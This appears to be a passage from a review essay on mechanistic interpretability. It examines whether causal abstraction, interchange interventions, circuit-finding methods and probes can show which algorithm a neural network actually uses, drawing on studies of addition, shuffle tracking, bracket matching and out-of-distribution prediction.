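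A simple example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, by looking up the answer in a table of 1,000 sums. It never computes a + b, but its activations are different for every input, so they identify the input, which determines a + b. The alignment map can therefore give the network's state two new coordinates, each encoding the whole input. It labels one "a + b" and uses the other for everything else.

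Now we replace the "a + b" coordinate with the one from 6, 8 and 1. No real input produces the resulting combination of codes, so we can choose which activations the map assigns to it. The algorithm predicts 18, so we choose activations that make the network output 18, perhaps ones very close to its state for 9, 5 and 4. There are infinitely many such states, enough to give each combination its own and keep the map reversible. Every swap then gives the predicted output, but the map has done the addition. The same construction would work for an algorithm that begins with b + c.

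To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, the researchers used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the hierarchical equality task, which uses two pairs of objects, these maps were over 80 per cent accurate even on an untrained network with random weights. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables seemed to become harder to find in the third layer of a trained network. This pattern disappeared with the more powerful maps, so the conclusion about where the network computes something depended on the choice of map.

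They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a powerful map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption. But their activations still carry information about the names, and the map can do the remaining computation.

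A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful map scored nearly 100 per cent before, during and after this point, so its success provides almost no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm. Simpler maps reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to extract, which is some evidence that the model has come to use it.

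### Pails of water and finite machines

Philosophers had met a similar problem long before. Early theories held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this makes computation trivial, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. *Beyond Formal Structure* (Miłkowski, 2011) explains that Putnam's proof relies on combining physical states at will. Suppose a pail of water passes through four different states in four seconds, and we want it to implement a machine that alternates between "on" and "off". If we define "on" as the first or third state and "off" as the second or fourth, the water goes through the machine's states in the right order.

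David Chalmers replied that the causal structure of the system has to mirror the structure of the computation. A computation usually has several variables, so each must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the variables do. The match must also hold for states that never occurred. If the machine had started in the "off" state, it would have gone to "on", but nothing about the water makes the corresponding claim true. Miłkowski adds that causal explanations should posit as few things as possible, which counts against states assembled only to make a mapping work.

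Causal abstraction already includes most of what Chalmers asked for, since it gives each variable its own part of the translated state and tests what would happen if the variable had a different value. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. The theorem is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, while Putnam's argument applies even to a pail of water. This restriction does little to settle a dispute about mechanism, since lookup tables and heuristics can also give the right answers.

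### Limits on the alignment map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still define implementation by causal abstraction. Even a contrived map gives someone real control over the network, because every intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts. But they think a true claim of implementation is a good explanation only if it also predicts what the system will do on untested inputs or after further learning.

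They illustrate the problem with a circuit that solves the task with two pairs of objects. It compares the first pair, but works out the final answer directly from all four objects, without separately comparing the second pair. The result of the second comparison can be deduced from the first comparison and the final answer, so a reversible map can present this circuit as one that makes both comparisons. But to imitate a change in the first comparison, a researcher has to set a value and also rewire the part that produces the final answer. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the two-comparison algorithm, even though it passes the formal test.

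Researchers commonly exclude such maps by allowing only linear ones. This is partly justified because a unit adds up weighted signals, so it can decode a linearly encoded quantity in one step, whereas a contrived code would take many layers to decode. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role has a non-linear code. However, some small recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time, do use such codes. When they learn to repeat sequences, they store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. A researcher who allows only linear maps could therefore miss an algorithm that a network uses.

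A more direct check is to test whether the map generalises. In an additional experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a powerful map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. Its accuracy was low, so it had not found a general variable for the order of the names. This is a transfer test of the explanation instead of the network. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for all inputs, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample.

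An explanation that generalises can also predict behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others on tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. The study used linear maps and found that internal variables helped to predict when a model would succeed on altered versions of these tasks, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model succeeded when it matched the new input to its existing procedure.

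Simplicity is harder to apply. Méloux and colleagues tried preferring the smallest circuits, but several explanations remained, and they doubted that one extra unit was a good reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a network's states match the two-comparison algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, while the simpler one lets us say that the network made a mistake. We face the same choice when deciding whether a network adds badly or computes some other function correctly. Causal abstraction by itself favours saying that it computes the other function correctly.

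*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives a more formal limit. It starts with a network's state already divided into blocks, one for each concept, and identifies which changes of code preserve that division. Changing the code within a block, such as by storing each digit as 9 minus itself, always preserves it. Any change that mixes blocks destroys at least one possible explanation built on them. For example, take two true-or-false variables and replace the first with a record of whether they differ. Setting the original first variable to "false" now requires copying the second variable into the new one instead of setting one block to a fixed value. The result helps to separate harmless differences between alignment maps from serious ones, but it assumes the blocks are already known, and finding them is the hard part in a real network.

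### A carry that the model doesn't need

Even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama3.1-8B, which gets about 99 per cent of such sums right. Their base input was 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and their source input was 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the model has a state for the carry, replacing the base's state with the source's should lower the answer by ten, to 81.

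Rotations alone could not reliably produce this result. The researchers then let the map stretch and skew two of the rotated directions, and the swaps worked much better. A tester might well have concluded from this that Llama adds by columns and that earlier methods had been too weak to find the carry.

A simplified case shows how such a map can mislead. Suppose one number in the network's state, p, is 1 when the sum needs a carry and 0 when it doesn't, and the later layers ignore it. Another number, q, is normally 0, and the later layers add 10q to the answer. A linear map can label p "the carry" and use q − p for the rest of the state. For 27 + 64, p is 1 and q is 0, so q − p is −1. If we change p to 0 and hold q − p at −1, q has to become −1, and the answer falls from 91 to 81. This is the predicted effect of removing the carry, but it occurs because the map ties together two numbers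 that are unrelated in the network. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

Three findings suggest that the carry in Llama is of this kind. One direction in the map separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a different direction, at right angles to it, shifted the answer by ten. Removing both directions from the model's activations lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The researchers could also use the presence of a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, whereas a real carry would shift it only by ten. The removal test is not conclusive by itself, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

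Using the same method on Pythia-1B, the researchers changed the verb from "is" to "are" with a swap based on whether the subject of a sentence was a man or a woman, even though English verbs do not agree with gender. They also proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

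Geiger and colleagues set three requirements for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent it. A parasite feature meets the first requirement but not the second. High interchange-intervention accuracy shows that the altered state can control the output, but not that the network normally controls its output that way, so it doesn't establish that the second requirement is met, although it was meant to.

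### What interventions add to outputs

An intervention can still distinguish systems that no test of outputs could. A table of 1,000 sums and an algorithm that begins with a + b give the same answer for every set of three digits. But the algorithm also implies a particular result of the intervention for each of the million pairs of base and source inputs. There is no reason to expect a table to produce those results under a simple map that the researcher fitted to other inputs. The results are therefore evidence about the states between input and output, and Buller thought such evidence was necessary for choosing between weakly equivalent procedures.

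The evidence covers only the variables in the proposed algorithm, not how the network computes each one. A network could look up a + b in a table of 100 sums, or find it by combining cues for rough size and last digit, and then add c. Swapping the value of a + b would give the right output in both cases, because the proposed algorithm treats a + b as a single step. To find out whether the network follows a rule within that step, a researcher needs to test smaller variables, such as the carry.

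Both methods also need assumptions that their own data can't supply. Anderson's mimicry argument showed that behaviour can identify a representation only if we limit the processes that use it. Similarly, interventions can identify an algorithm only if we limit how a network might encode the variables. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about networks, lists other assumptions behind experiments that swap activations: the chosen parts must account for every causal path, the swap must not activate a normally inactive path, and the measured output must reflect the property of interest. The paper finds that researchers often leave these assumptions unstated.

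An assumption about encoding is easier to check than Anderson's assumptions about mental processes. Researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, test the map on new inputs, or remove from the network the directions the map uses. The map that succeeded on models with random weights fails the first check, the map that did not work on new names fails the second, and the supposed carry in Llama fails the third. Passing all three would not make an explanation unique, but requiring all three would exclude many explanations that interchange-intervention accuracy does not rule out.

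Researchers could also test the claim using the network's mistakes, which requires both kinds of evidence. If a network uses a state for the carry, it should sometimes answer 81 to 27 + 64 because that state wrongly indicates that there is nothing to carry. Researchers could collect sums where the network's answer is exactly ten too low, read the state in each, and see whether correcting the state corrects the answer.

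## Studies of networks with a known algorithm or with both kinds of evidence

Reading and correcting Llama's supposed carry would test one explanation of how it adds, but researchers couldn't confirm the result because nobody knows which algorithm Llama actually uses. They can avoid this problem by building networks whose algorithm they already know and checking whether their methods find it. When they can't do that, they can collect behavioural and internal evidence on the same network and see whether the two agree.

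### Planting an algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test their tools on networks they fully understand. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a second network to recover the program from such weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it wrote computed the right function. Roughly 40 per cent were therefore weakly equivalent to the original without matching it. Some of the differences may be trivial, such as two independent steps in a different order. But Thurnherr and Riesen counted every program that computed the right function as valid, and by that standard a lookup table would be a valid account of a network that does column addition.

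Compiled networks are also unrealistic because most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used compiled networks as templates for training more natural transformers. They trained each new transformer until interchange interventions had the same effects in it as in its template.

That was not enough, because the researchers found that parts outside the planned circuit could still affect the output in real networks with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and one unit holds 3x, as planned. Two other units each hold x, and the later layers add one and subtract the other. These two cancel, so swapping the planned unit always gives the predicted output, but swapping just one of the others changes the answer. The researchers therefore added a penalty whenever swapping a part outside the planned circuit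 changed the output. This produced a collection of 86 small transformers with planted circuits.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran five circuit-finding methods on 16 such networks. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. EAP estimates each connection's importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes, and EAP-IG averages several such estimates. Subnetwork probing learns which connections, or which whole components, it can switch off while preserving the behaviour. The first two columns of figures are medians for circuits no larger than the planted one. The last column is an average over circuits of many sizes. A score near 1 in that column means the circuits behave like the full network.

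| Method | Reported connections that were real | Real connections found | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% | 0.96 |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% | 0.95 |
| EAP | 60% | 59% | 0.83 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 50% | 47% | 0.95 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 50% | 36% | 0.86 |

The methods typically missed about half of the planted circuit, and 30 to 50 per cent of what they reported was wrong. EAP found more of the real connections than subnetwork probing did, but its circuits preserved the network's behaviour less well. A circuit can therefore reproduce a network's behaviour without being the circuit the network uses.

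The results look much better on a more common measure, AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random real connection above a random false one. The best methods had median AUROCs of about 0.95. But real connections are rare. In a network where 15 of 262 connections are real, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a typical real connection still ranks below about 12 false ones.

Even a perfect score would only locate the algorithm, since a list of connections doesn't show what passes along them. It's also not quite certain that the planted circuits include everything the networks use. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping or averaging the activations of parts outside the circuit had little effect, but setting them to zero did have an effect. They suspect that this last test is unreliable, which is plausible, because it can put a network in a state it never normally reaches.

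These networks are tiny and each does one task. Gupta and colleagues see this as a reason for pessimism, because a method that fails on them can hardly be trusted on a large language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that success on artificial networks may also not carry over to ordinary ones. In its tests on completing a sentence with the right name, different methods found different parts of the circuit that researchers had mapped by hand, and none found all of it.

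### Two ways to keep track of shuffles

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides the fullest comparison of internal and behavioural evidence on the same networks. The researchers trained language models to read a sequence of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and give the objects' order after each shuffle. Most experiments began with Pythia-160M, a small open model.

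A network can take a shortcut by computing parity, which is whether a sequence of shuffles is odd or even. We can build any shuffle from swaps of two objects, and the shuffle is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. The whole sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd shuffles, whatever their order. The network can therefore compute parity without working out where any object is, and parity rules out half of the possible final orders.

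The researchers listed four algorithms in advance, and worked out what a probe of each layer should find if a network used it:

| Algorithm | How it works | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more shuffle in each layer | The order, for sequences one shuffle longer at each layer |
| Parallel | Combines all the shuffles in a fixed number of layers | The order of every sequence, from the same layer onwards |
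| Associative | Merges neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then fours, then eights | The order, for sequences twice as long at each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds parity first, and the rest by merging | Parity in an early layer, the order later |

Merging works because the result of four shuffles is the result of the first two followed by the result of the last two. Each layer can double the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since seven doublings give 128.

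The networks consistently matched either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Sometimes two networks learned different algorithms even though only the order of their training data differed. The researchers checked the probes by copying activations from one sequence into another that differed only in its first shuffle, and probing and copying always classified a network the same way. In the parity-associative networks, copying at certain middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected from that algorithm. These networks also had attention heads that concentrated on odd shuffles, while the associative networks had no such heads.

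For behavioural evidence, the researchers tested each network on increasingly long sequences and found the length at which accuracy fell below 98 per cent, both for the full order and for parity alone. In the associative networks, these two lengths were the same. In the parity-associative networks, parity remained reliable on sequences that were too long for the full order. With three objects, knowing the parity leaves three possible orders, so such a network should still give the right order about a third of the time, compared with a sixth for guessing.

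The two kinds of evidence agreed here, but only because the researchers knew to score parity separately, which revealed the difference between the two types of network. Accuracy on the full order was close to perfect up to some length and then dropped steeply in both types. The associative networks tended to stay accurate at greater lengths, but that would have been a weak basis for telling the types apart.

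The patterns of error also appeared early in training. Associative networks learned parity and order together, while the others learned parity first. In later experiments, the researchers therefore classified networks from their accuracy curves after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the internal signs to develop. They found that they could influence which algorithm a network used by training it on another task first. Networks that first learned to predict parity went on to use the parity-associative algorithm, while those that first learned to predict the next item in documents with recurring topics used the associative one. This is a good use of a behavioural test because internal evidence had already established which algorithm each type of curve indicated in networks of this kind.

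The researchers stress that the signs are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. They also suspect that the parity-associative networks complete the order by a brittle method that may involve memorised cases. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its transformers also had to combine shuffles of five objects, and they seem to have learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length. Such a network might merge shuffles at every length without having one procedure for all of them.

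### Low scores that hide a rule

A network can follow a rule perfectly and still get most answers wrong if the rule determines only part of the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained networks on many versions of the shuffling task. On long sequences of shuffles of four objects, which have 24 possible orders, their transformers got the parity right more than 99 per cent of the time but the exact order only about 8.3 per cent of the time. That is one in twelve, the accuracy we'd expect from a network that gets the parity right and picks at random among the 12 orders with that parity.

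The same calculation worked for other sets of operations, with nothing adjusted to fit the data. In two of them, the networks learned to sort the possible results into three classes. Each class has four results in one set and eight in the other, and accuracy was very close to 25 and 12.5 per cent respectively. Rearranging the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions, so these networks mostly ignored order. Zhang and Li proved that a network that ignores order can't do much better than this on long random sequences.

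Six recurrent networks learned to track even shuffles of five objects, which have 60 possible orders. Partway through training, they were right about a third of the time. Their errors showed that they were tracking the positions of two particular objects, which leaves three possible orders for the rest.

Zhang and Li then looked for this information inside the networks. They averaged the internal states for each of the 20 possible positions of the two objects. In four of the networks, three dimensions were enough to separate the averages, which lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. The other two required seven. When they copied just these components from one sequence into another, the network's predictions over the next 50 shuffles followed the copied positions 90 to 99.9 per cent of the time. When they copied everything else instead, the predictions followed the original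 positions almost as reliably.

In this study the behavioural results suggested the mechanism and the interventions confirmed it. The networks had a general procedure for updating the positions of two objects, which is a rule by the definition used here. A tester who recorded only the score of 33 per cent might have concluded that the networks were relying on unreliable shortcuts.

### Rules and remembered examples

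Experimenters who control the training data can also design a behavioural test around what the network has seen. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts such a design from psychology. Suppose a network learns that red circles belong to class A and blue circles and blue squares belong to class B. We then show it a red square, a combination it has never seen.

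Colour alone explains all the examples, so a learner that uses the simplest rule puts the red square in class A. A different learner might compare the red square with each whole example. The red square shares one property with the red circle (class A), one with the blue square (class B) and none with the blue circle (class B). If each mismatch halves the similarity, class A scores 0.5 and class B scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so this learner answers B with a probability of 60 per cent.

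Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks generalised from examples and learned some features more readily than others. A network that learns colour more easily than shape would answer A without any preference for rules, so the design has to measure the two tendencies separately.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) used the same kind of test on small transformers. They generalised entirely by the rule when they had learned the classes during training, but entirely by similarity when the examples came in the prompt. Earlier training on sequences that required a rule removed this preference for similarity. The same network design can therefore show both patterns, so it is hard to defend any general claim that transformers are one kind of learner or the other.

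This test measures whether a network ignores irrelevant features. In Hahn and Chater's terms, that is abstraction, but a rule also requires a strict match. A network could ignore shape completely and still treat a purple square as half red. The test is good evidence about how a network generalises, but it does not show which steps produce the answer.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

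In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models whose internal states look alike also reason alike. They used 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and based the main analysis on the 14 smaller ones. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each from mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

The researchers compared the models using centred kernel alignment, which measures how far problems that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another. A score of 1 means that the problems' activations have the same arrangement in both models, apart from rotation and overall scale. The researchers report three dissociations.

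The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. The score was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct algorithms, so successful models have to converge on a common method. This is hard to reconcile with the networks that add or track shuffles perfectly by different methods.

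The models were also alike in their earlier layers but not in their later ones, with scores of 0.875 and 0.274. The researchers split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. They conclude that models encode problems similarly and then reason differently. That may be right, but some of the divergence could come from the models' different token vocabularies, since the later layers also prepare the output.

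The third dissociation is between the information models represent and the information they use. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was 66 per cent accurate on other models, slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5 per cent on a larger set of 224. So the models hardly used this information. But it indicates how difficult a problem is and isn't a step in solving it, and the experiment doesn't test whether the models use the other information they represent in common.

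The most damaging result for the measure is that untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against one another, while trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison. A high score can therefore come from the shared design of transformers, even without training. The study doesn't identify the models' reasoning steps, so it can't show directly that those steps differ, but it gives a strong reason not to infer a shared algorithm from similar representations.

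### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Most internal evidence is used to predict how a network will behave when researchers interfere with it. For example, removing heuristic neurons from Llama lowered its accuracy most on the sums those neurons covered. Predicting how an intact network will respond to new kinds of input is a harder test of an account of its internals, because any user could observe a wrong prediction.

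In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up such a test with 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on a string such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes the second pair before opening it.

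All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like "())(", most fell into two groups, one for each rule. A third, smaller group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This heuristic would get only about three quarters of the training examples right, so these networks can't have relied on it for familiar strings, and no test on such strings would have revealed it. The researchers think the heuristic was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

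The researchers then looked at attention on familiar strings only. In some networks, certain attention heads separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from the other positions. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings, so internal evidence from familiar strings predicted which rule a network would follow on new ones.

However, when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some types had been working against the nesting rule. The effects of disabling a head on familiar strings were only weakly related to the effects on new ones. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned statements into questions, similar attention patterns again predicted use of the rule, but disabling the heads did not change behaviour on new sentences.

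The heads were therefore a sign that a network followed the rule, but they were not the mechanism that carried it out. Such a sign is enough to predict behaviour, which was the researchers' aim, but not to show which algorithm a network runs. The researchers also needed a large population of similar networks to establish that the sign was reliable, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading language model to compare.

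Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, got better predictions from states that do have a causal role. This is the study with prices in lira that Geiger and colleagues cite. The researchers found the internal variables that a language model used on familiar prompts, then changed the prompts and tried to predict which answers would be correct.

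Their best method copies the variable's state from the new prompt into several familiar ones. If the model then gives the same answer as it gave to the new prompt, it is probably still using the procedure that worked before, and its answer is probably right. On familiar prompts, the method predicted correctness about as well as the model's confidence did, which a tester can read from its output probabilities. On unfamiliar prompts, it beat the earlier methods by an average of 13.84 per cent on AUROC, which is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

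Causal variables were thus most useful where behavioural confidence was least reliable. However, the method requires running the model on each new prompt before the answer can be assessed, so it can detect failures but cannot predict them. In the bracket networks, attention patterns on familiar strings alone could be used to predict which rule a network would follow, even though some of the attention heads used for the prediction worked against that rule.
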